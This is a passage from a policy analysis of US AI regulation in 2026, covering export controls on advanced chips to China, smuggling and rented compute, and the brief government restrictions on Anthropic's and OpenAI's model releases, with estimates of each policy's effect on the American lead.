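The compute formula used earlier implies that a rule adding 2% to training costs shortens the lead by about five days. If an accident would halt American development for six months, the rule would make up for that loss by lowering the chance of such an accident by about three percentage points. The pauses of 2026 support the idea that accidents cause delays, though they lasted weeks rather than months. They followed incidents during testing and training, and a rule that covers only released models might not have prevented those incidents. The reply also depends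 on an accident stopping only the country where it happened. A catastrophe that hurt China and the United States equally would be a reason for caution, but it wouldn't change the lead.

**Security rules can stop rivals from stealing models.** A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets its abilities without paying to train it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its work. Companies have their own reasons to prevent theft, but the nation may lose more than they would, so the externality argument also applies to security. If a theft would erase a seven-month lead, a security rule that delays development by five days is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by just over two percentage points.

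It is harder to say whether a particular rule would achieve that. S.B. 53's duty to report on security might embarrass a careless company, but it doesn't set a security standard. Even perfect protection of the weights wouldn't stop a rival from hiring away researchers, reading published papers or training on a model's answers. The reply supports duties on security, but it doesn't justify other safety rules in the same law.

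### When a safety rule raises or lowers the lead

The effect on a lead in model capability comes down to four quantities, each measured in expected days:

Change in lead = delay to rivals + accident delays avoided + losses to theft avoided − delay at home

A rule lengthens the lead when it slows domestic developers only a little and prevents events that would shorten the lead by months. Tests for dangerous abilities and strong security for model weights could do this if they work. They would need to lower the chance of an accident or a theft by only two or three percentage points, according to the calculations above.

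A rule shrinks a country's lead when it interrupts research at home, rivals carry on, and it prevents few accidents. Suppose two reviews a year each stopped work on the next model for 30 days. To make up for the lost time by preventing accidents alone, they would have to cut the yearly chance of an accident that halts work for six months by about 33 percentage points, which is possible only if that chance is already at least that high.

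The lead stays about the same when rivals lose as much time as domestic developers do. A treaty that both countries obey would have this effect. Delaying only the release of models would also have it if foreign developers depend entirely on copying released models, although domestic users would have to wait longer for each one.

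## Licensing advanced chips

The American government can stop American companies from selling chips to a laboratory in Hangzhou, though it can't order the laboratory to slow down. Chip licensing therefore mainly burdens foreign developers. American AI developers lose nothing directly and may find chips easier to buy. In the United States, the cost falls on chip designers such as Nvidia and on the companies that make chipmaking machines.

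### What an exporter has to prove

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, decides which chips need a licence based mainly on their speed. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200, the company's most advanced chip licensed for export to China, has a TPP of about 16,000.

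The exporter applies for the licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application with other agencies. Most advanced chips bound for China face a presumption of denial, meaning that officials normally refuse the licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

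An exporter that wants this treatment must certify that the sale won't make any American customer wait longer, and that making the chips won't take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. An independent American laboratory tests samples before each shipment leaves. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for this inspection, and that the US government collects a 25% duty on them there.

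BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year and estimated that the paperwork for each would take 29.7 minutes. That estimate excludes laboratory tests and the work of gathering supply data, but even with those included, an exporter's main cost is the sale it loses if officials refuse the license.

The volume limit applies to each product separately, so it doesn't cap China's total. If American customers have bought a million H200s, Nvidia may send China 500,000, and AMD has a separate allowance for its equivalent chip, the MI325X. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* objects that the controls don't protect the American advantage in compute.

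### Smuggling and rented chips

The simplest way round a licence is to sell chips to a company in a third country that passes them on. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 chips have been smuggled, which suggests that this works well. BIS has only about $50 million a year for its work on chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List of companies that face special licence requirements. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then conceded under oath that some of its chips had ended up in China. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

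A Chinese company could also rent chips in someone else's data centre, and for years it was unclear whether this broke any rule. An October 2023 regulation barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, but it didn't mention rented computing. BIS had advised companies that selling computing capacity fell outside export law, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It even lobbied for a bill that would give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026 it took the position that the 2023 regulation had banned such rentals all along.

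By then the business was huge. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of the new capacity was for Chinese companies.

### From a ban to licences and back

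The Biden administration introduced the first broad controls in October 2022, restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China, and a year later BIS widened the controls to cover them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) describes this change as closing loopholes. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

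In its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence for advanced chips everywhere except the United States and 18 allies and partners, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, received national quotas. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this to the Allies' rationing in the First World War. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

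The Trump administration was less consistent about China. It banned the H20 in April 2025, reversed the ban in July, and began issuing licences in August in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to use the chip, citing security concerns. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, almost six times as powerful as the H20 by one estimate, and the government's share rose to 25%. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia’s H200 Chip to China* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, saw the H200 as a compromise that would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without lifting China past the United States.

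On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that are normally confidential. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS had approved 879,868 of them under this policy. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, though both are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

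Hardly any of these chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none had arrived by May and that a Commerce official said in July there had been very few shipments. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

### The interim rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule, effective three days later, that explicitly covers rented chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

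Developers train the biggest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A Chinese start-up can therefore rent enough chips for small projects without triggering the requirement, but not enough to train a frontier model. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so a company can't easily avoid the limit by combining several small clusters.

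The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. American companies' data centres there are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments each month. Foreign factories face tighter checks before they can supply advanced chips designed by Chinese companies. The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

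Some companies reacted within days. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips.

### Three bills in the defence package

Congress may take some of these decisions away from the president. Lawmakers had worked on three chip bills for months before a scandal gave the bills new momentum in November 2026. The sponsors then pushed to add them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

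| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips, a generation beyond the H200, to China for at least 18 months, and restricts remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Presses allies to stop selling China most of the chipmaking machines it can still buy |

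These descriptions come from Eastland's early December report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft of the AI Overwatch Act that would have made the ban permanent. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills in the defence package. When Eastland reported this, congressional leaders had not yet released the final text and Congress still had to vote on it.

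By mid-November the White House had not endorsed the bills, but it had added language on overseas data centres to one and given technical advice on another, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The previous year, the White House had backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

Nvidia and other chip companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to install Nvidia's software for locating chips. The announcement weakens the companies' objection, although software that works for cooperative customers might not catch a determined smuggler.

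### Why the camps divide differently over chips

Many opponents of rules for AI models also want to sell chips to China. Sacks opposes AI safety regulation and supported the H200 sales. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he endorsed a post attacking the AI Overwatch Act for limiting Trump's authority. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive has endorsed binding tests before models are released, and the company wants tighter chip controls. Scott Alexander favors light safety rules for models and strict limits on chip sales.

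Part of the disagreement is about which lead matters. If the aim is a lead in model capability, China should have as few good chips as possible. If the aim is a lead in worldwide use, American companies need customers, and a company that builds its data centres around Huawei's chips may not switch back to American ones. Huang makes the second argument, as does a former congressman in Townhall. His article, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), argues that a country's choice of chips helps determine whose software and services it uses.

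Alexander accuses the chip sellers of inconsistency. Some of them say that scarcity forces Chinese researchers to use chips more efficiently. He replies that, if so, America should want very strict safety rules, because these would raise training costs and force American researchers to become efficient too. This is a good answer to the scarcity argument but not to the argument about customers, since someone who wants American products to dominate world markets can consistently oppose obstacles to selling either models or chips.

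Not everyone fits the pattern. Graylin and Rosenwasser want more regulation of AI at home and fewer export controls. Mast publicly told Sacks that he would advise Trump not to sell H200s. The administration licensed those chips while resisting binding rules on models, then restricted rented computing. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

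Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* discusses a deeper reason for the split, which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman set out in *Foreign Affairs*. The better policy depends largely on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off for a long time. If it accelerates, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and protecting it would be well worth the lost chip sales. If it levels off, China will probably catch up anyway, and market share may be the more lasting advantage.

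### What chip sales would do to the lead

Alexander's figures come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours strict controls. It projected that, without smuggling or new sales, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10. If Washington also allowed sales of the slimmed-down Blackwell chip under discussion in late 2025, the ratio would be about 2. Officials including the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, blocked those sales.

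If training compute grows fivefold a year, the compute formula used earlier gives a lead of about 17 months for a ratio of 10 and about five months for a ratio of 2. But IFP's ratios cover only newly added chips, and both countries already have many others. To see the effect of one year, suppose the United States starts with 7.2 times China's compute, as in Epoch AI's figures, and doubles its own total during the year.

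| IFP scenario for 2026 | Ratio of new compute | Lead after one year | Lead if the ratio lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling, no new sales | 31 | 18 months | 26 months |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | 10 | 16 months | 17 months |
| Smuggling and Blackwell sales | 2 | 8.5 months | 5 months |

One year of Blackwell sales would thus shorten the lead by more than seven months compared with smuggling alone. Losing the full 12 months would take several years of such sales. Alexander mentions another IFP scenario, with aggressive exports, in which China ends up with more compute than the United States.

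The same test applies to the H200 sales. If smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, its total was equivalent to about two million H100s. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, with better memory. Delivering all the approved chips at once would have increased China's compute by 44% and shortened the lead by 12 × ln(1.44) / ln(5), or 2.7 months. As with compliance costs, the loss doesn't depend on how long the lead was.

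| Chips delivered | Growth in China's compute | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 879,868, the number approved | 44% | 2.7 months |
| 2 million | 100% | 5.2 months |
| 3.4 million, the number requested | 170% | 7.4 months |

The two million chips in the middle row are close to IFP's estimate, cited by the Carnegie Endowment, that China would buy "more than 2 million" in a year without any restrictions. Even the approved chips would have shortened the American lead by far more than the five days that would be lost to Alexander's 2% rise in training costs. The 3.4 million chips that companies requested would have shortened it by slightly more than the entire average gap between American and Chinese models.

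These figures are probably too high, because the calculation assumes that every licensed chip adds to China's compute. Some would have replaced chips that Chinese companies were already renting, smuggling or buying from Huawei. That compute was also growing. If it would have doubled anyway by the time the approved chips arrived, their effect falls to about 1.5 months. So few chips were delivered that the H200 decision can hardly have changed the lead by mid-2026.

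CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives a similar reason for caution in its estimate of the starting point. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of only 3.1. American chips are better on average, so the ratio of computing power is higher. CSIS also thinks the decisive question is whether China can concentrate enough compute in one place to support at least one leading developer, which national totals don't show. A few hundred thousand H200s held by one company could matter more than the formula suggests.

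Hopper chips would be good enough for training frontier models. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the Institute for Progress expected developers to keep using H100s and H200s for this throughout 2026. Chips of that generation supplied over 70% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus in June 2025. Compute also has uses beyond training. OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A country with more chips can run more experiments and serve more customers, then spend the revenue on further research.

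### Whether the controls backfired

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls have failed. They write that after three years of restrictions the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, and that the policy may have sped this up by forcing China to build cheaper, open and self-sufficient technology.

The gap did narrow on several measures, but the timing doesn't show why. Chinese models might have caught up even faster with unlimited American chips. To show that the controls backfired, Graylin and Rosenwasser would need evidence that scarcity helped Chinese developers more than it hurt them. The available evidence about individual laboratories suggests the opposite. The New York Times opinion article *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance* cites reports that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a new system on Chinese chips in the summer of 2025. DeepSeek later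 named limited computing power as the main reason its latest model trailed American ones. Alexander adds that Chinese models use compute no more efficiently than American ones, although the scarcity argument implies that they should.

Anthropic attributes China's progress to talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation. Smuggling and rental on this scale show that the controls leaked, but controls can fail to stop a rival without helping it.

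Chinese open models have also spread quickly since the controls began. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between many companies' models, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. OpenRouter's users are probably more willing than most to switch to a cheaper model, and the figure excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Companies also publish models without being short of chips, as Meta did while holding some of the largest stocks in the world. Open models are attractive mainly because they are cheap and customers can run them on their own machines, which would be true with or without export controls.

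### Beijing and Huawei

Supporters of chip sales hope to keep China dependent on American technology and so weaken its own chip industry. Beijing seems determined to prevent this. It discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and later of the H200, although the H200 was better than any available Chinese chip. Tom's Hardware reports that officials also considered letting companies import H200s only if they bought Chinese chips as well.

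This makes it hard to blame American controls for China's drive to make its own chips. Beijing kept up that drive when Washington offered to sell chips, and days after Trump's H200 announcement there were reports of another $70 billion for domestic production. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy local chips, since an American supplier might lose its licence at any time. Chinese buyers were still eager for H200s, as the 3.4 million requested chips suggest, but Beijing held them back.

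Chinese output is growing, though. Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. According to AI Frontiers, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C. If all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs, its half-year output would equal about 430,000 H200s, or half of what BIS approved. This comparison is rough because Huawei also sells other models. As Chinese production grows, each American chip adds proportionally less to China's total, so both the danger of selling it and the benefit of withholding it shrink.

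Further growth may be difficult. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips China makes with its older machines are usable, compared with the usual 80%. An analyst at the broker Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their designs any further with the tools they have. Export controls are more clearly a cause of this limit than of the popularity of Chinese models, because the Netherlands has never let the chipmaking-equipment firm ASML sell its most advanced machines to China.

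The former congressman writing in Townhall bases his warning on satellite exports. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed supply chains without American parts and advertised their satellites as free of those rules, which makes the link to the controls unusually clear. But foreign companies could already build good satellites, whereas China still can't match Nvidia's best chips, so the warning applies most strongly to products that already have close substitutes.

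### Lost sales and research

Nvidia's losses on the H20 in 2025 are easy to attribute to export controls because it had designed the chip for China and couldn't readily sell it elsewhere. The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China* reports that Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge after the April ban, and that the actual charge was $1 billion lower because it could reuse some materials. Nvidia also warned that it would lose $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

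Nvidia's later losses in China have more than one cause, because Beijing was discouraging purchases even when Washington allowed them. Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, though it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can also replace a lost Chinese sale by making chips for another buyer instead. If an American developer buys them, American compute increases.

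The companies that make chipmaking machines have more to lose. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, during the first years of the controls. Chinese factories may have been stocking up before the rules tightened further. China still provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and it provides a larger share at America's Applied Materials and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

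If ASML lost all its Chinese revenue and cut research in proportion, its research budget would fall by 19%. That is an upper limit, since the Match Act wouldn't stop every sale and ASML could accept lower profits to protect its research. Such a cut could slow the improvement of the machines that American chips also depend on. Chinese suppliers would also gain customers. Bernstein estimates that their share of machine sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. This rise coincides with the controls, but also with heavy state support.

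A ban on servicing machines already in China might help those suppliers further. A pseudonymous specialist quoted in the same Hindustan Times article warns that the machines could pass to a Chinese competitor, which could take them apart to learn how they work and hire ASML's local staff. The version of the Match Act that Scott approved would let ASML keep servicing restricted machines if it first gets permission from the American government.

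## How the United States moved to approving model releases

Before June 2026, American export controls had covered chips and chipmaking machines but never an AI model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, ten days after Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI. Two weeks later OpenAI held back the public launch of its newest model at the government's request. No statute required either company to get approval before releasing a model, so the events of that summer give some evidence of how much de facto licensing can delay a developer.

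### Deregulation in 2025

Trump began his second term by removing federal requirements for AI developers. He revoked Biden's order on AI and, on 23 January 2025, signed his own, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that this change discarded a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' adversarial tests. The government thus gave up an early source of information about the kind of risk that alarmed it in 2026.

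The administration also tried to stop states from writing their own rules. A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

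An executive order can't repeal a state law, as the privacy group EPIC has repeatedly argued, but federal pressure can still affect what states pass. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lawmakers in both states may have had other reasons. California and New York kept their frontier AI laws, and Illinois passed its own.

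### A voluntary review with a disclaimer

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials and the developer choose those partners together.

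The 30 days come before the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that, so the whole wait could be longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes ways the review could instead be too weak. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the dangers. The order also provides no new money for the work.

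Section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. That wording limits only what officials can do under the section, so they keep their powers under other laws, including export control laws. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a "stark contradiction" between this clause and what happened next. The contradiction in policy is plain, but the administration could restrict a model without breaching the order.

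### Two withdrawals and a delayed launch

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Officials believed that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable, or get past the safeguards that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. Just Security cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concern with the White House. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the risks were no different from those of other models already on the market.

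On 26 June the government let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies. Fable 5 was still blocked the next day, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. By 1 July, when Graylin and Rosenwasser published their article on the controls, the Commerce Department had also lifted the ban on Fable 5.

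OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. That day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that at the government's request the company would offer only a limited preview. About 20 government-approved partners received access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

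| Model | Restriction began | Restriction eased | Days | Share of a 4-month open-model lag | Share of a 7-month Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June, for over 100 approved companies | 14 | 11% | 7% |
| Fable 5 | 12 June | Between 27 June and 1 July | 15–19 | 12–16% | 7–9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 | 11% | 6% |

The lags are Epoch AI's averages for the best open models and for Chinese models. The GPT-5.6 figure is the most reliable of the three delays, because Altman said when he had meant to launch. The Fable figure covers only the ban, and customers may have waited a little longer for Anthropic to restore the service. The restored product was also more restricted. Londoño, of the Cato Institute, notes that it routes requests to weaker models more often, which the number of days doesn't reflect.

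By the compute formula used earlier, a rule that raised training costs by about 6% would cause a 13-day loss of progress. But the preview delayed OpenAI's sales, not necessarily its research, so such delays needn't add up from one model to the next.

The order to Anthropic could have done more harm because it covered employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect when they argue that it locked most American laboratories' engineers out of their own best models, since up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. The letter went to one company, and many foreign-born engineers are American citizens. Still, a ban lasting months would have interrupted research, and the lost time could have accumulated.

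The government restricted three models at two companies, each for less than three weeks. That falls short of the "almost complete moratorium on new releases" that a former Commerce Department adviser under Biden described to Politico. But he was speaking in late June, when nobody outside the government knew how long the restrictions would last, so companies planning launches had to allow for longer delays.

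A developer that followed the June order in full could wait longer than OpenAI did. Thirty days with the government and 13 with selected partners would total 43 days, which is 35% of a four-month lag or 20% of a seven-month one. Some of that time would overlap with tests the developer would have run anyway.

### GLM-5.2 and the foreign reaction

On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published another model. Graylin and Rosenwasser present both, along with Fugu Ultra from Japan's Sakana, as responses to the American ban. "None of this was coincidence," they write. Their evidence is the timing and the way the developers advertised the models.

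The timing of the releases is weak evidence that the American ban prompted them. The letter reached Anthropic on the evening of 12 June, already the morning of 13 June in China, and Z.ai could not have trained and tested a model in a day. At most it released a finished model early, or rewrote the announcement to promise access without borders. Rio's model must also have largely existed before the ban. Sakana's advertising is better evidence, because the company promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls" in its slogan. The ban probably helped foreign developers market their models, but it didn't improve the models themselves.

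Showing that rivals gained customers would require usage or contract data from before and after 12 June. Chinese models' large share of OpenRouter traffic isn't enough evidence, because it had been growing since late 2024. Customers who lost Fable could also have switched to OpenAI or Google, whose existing models stayed on sale, and the business Anthropic lost would then have stayed with American companies.

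RANE, a risk intelligence firm, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The second danger seems more serious. Allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when the United States cut them off without notice. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". Even the American defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to customers who want to control their own systems.

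A week before the ban, Trump had signed a memorandum that sought to prevent any company from disabling an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security observes that the Commerce Department then made Anthropic do to allies what the memorandum was meant to prevent. If allies respond by buying less American AI, the American lead in worldwide use will shrink slowly, with no immediate effect on model capability.

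### The security case and its critics

The government had a serious reason to act. A model that finds software vulnerabilities can help attackers as well as defenders, and hundreds of millions of people could use Fable. If its safeguards had failed, a hostile group could have used it to attack a bank or power network before officials finished a formal hearing. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the controls but accept that this danger could justify them. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

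By a rough calculation, even a small risk could justify a short ban. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $19 billion in early 2026, or about $52 million a day, so the company would have lost about $1 billion if the ban had stopped all of its revenue for 19 days. Averting a 1% chance of a $100 billion attack would have been worth the same amount. Anthropic's actual loss was surely smaller, because its other models stayed on sale, but customers who depended on Fable also had losses.

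Neither side published enough for outsiders to judge whether the ban averted any such risk. According to Londoño, the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no expert report. Anthropic says officials had earlier helped test the model and assured the company that it was safe. If Anthropic was right that other models posed the same risk, an attacker could have used one of those instead. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI policy and was about to join OpenAI, called the government's concerns "100 percent legitimate" but thought it was probably overreacting. He had earlier found the ban "baffling" because the same administration was loosening controls on chips for China.

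Critics object most to the lack of rules. Londoño points out that nobody outside the government knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what later made them safe enough. Anthropic got the controls lifted through private talks. A company in that position can't check whether officials treated its competitors the same way, and it has no decision to appeal.

The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use such power to help a company his family had invested in, or to give one political party early access to a model before an election. These abuses are hypothetical, but the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department began trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". The delay to GPT-5.6 is some evidence that the administration was not taking revenge on Anthropic, because OpenAI had no such dispute. But OpenAI received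 a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after it. Two cases are too few to tell whether officials were punishing Anthropic or reacting to different risks.

Executives at frontier companies told Politico that the informal controls were more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. One called them "a de facto European-style licensing regime", although the EU's AI Act lets developers release a model without waiting for approval. Paul Lekas, who represents leading AI companies at a trade association, said there was "a real need for a formal process". Others were afraid to press for one in case the White House retaliated. The industry had campaigned against regulation but was now asking for it, partly because a written rule would also bind the government.

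### The August framework and the September accord

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained. Officials have a reason to hide the tests, since a hostile group could learn from them which abilities the government fears most. That reason doesn't justify hiding the deadlines or how officials choose trusted partners. A startup approaching the frontier needs to know both, and it has fewer contacts in Washington than OpenAI.

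The White House accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary too. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The accord doesn't give the government power to block models, but it leaves in place the power the government used in June. A developer can still release a model without permission, but the government might then impose an export control.

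### Proposals for a formal system

Three state measures are the baseline for any federal law: California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027; and Illinois's S.B. 315, which passed in May 2026. None lets officials stop a release. The main federal proposals differ over whether federal officials should have that power and who should test models.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the Commerce Department acted against his company, Amodei asked for government approval of model releases. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass tests set by the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified outsider would test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or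 reverse a release because of these risks. Amodei also calls for protections against favouritism but leaves open what they would be.

OpenAI would make testing compulsory but give the tester no veto. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, would evaluate each covered model before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Legal liability for severe harm would be the main deterrent, but OpenAI states this liability only as a principle.

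In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft Great American AI Act on 4 June. The draft provides for published safety plans, licensed auditors who check compliance every six months, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They then turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

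The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The risk must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Lau and colleagues report that it would now also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which developers let AI do most of the work of building better AI.

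Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. Reuters reported that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block some releases (cited in Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

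| Proposal | Trigger | Tester | Deadline | Power to block | Appeal | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
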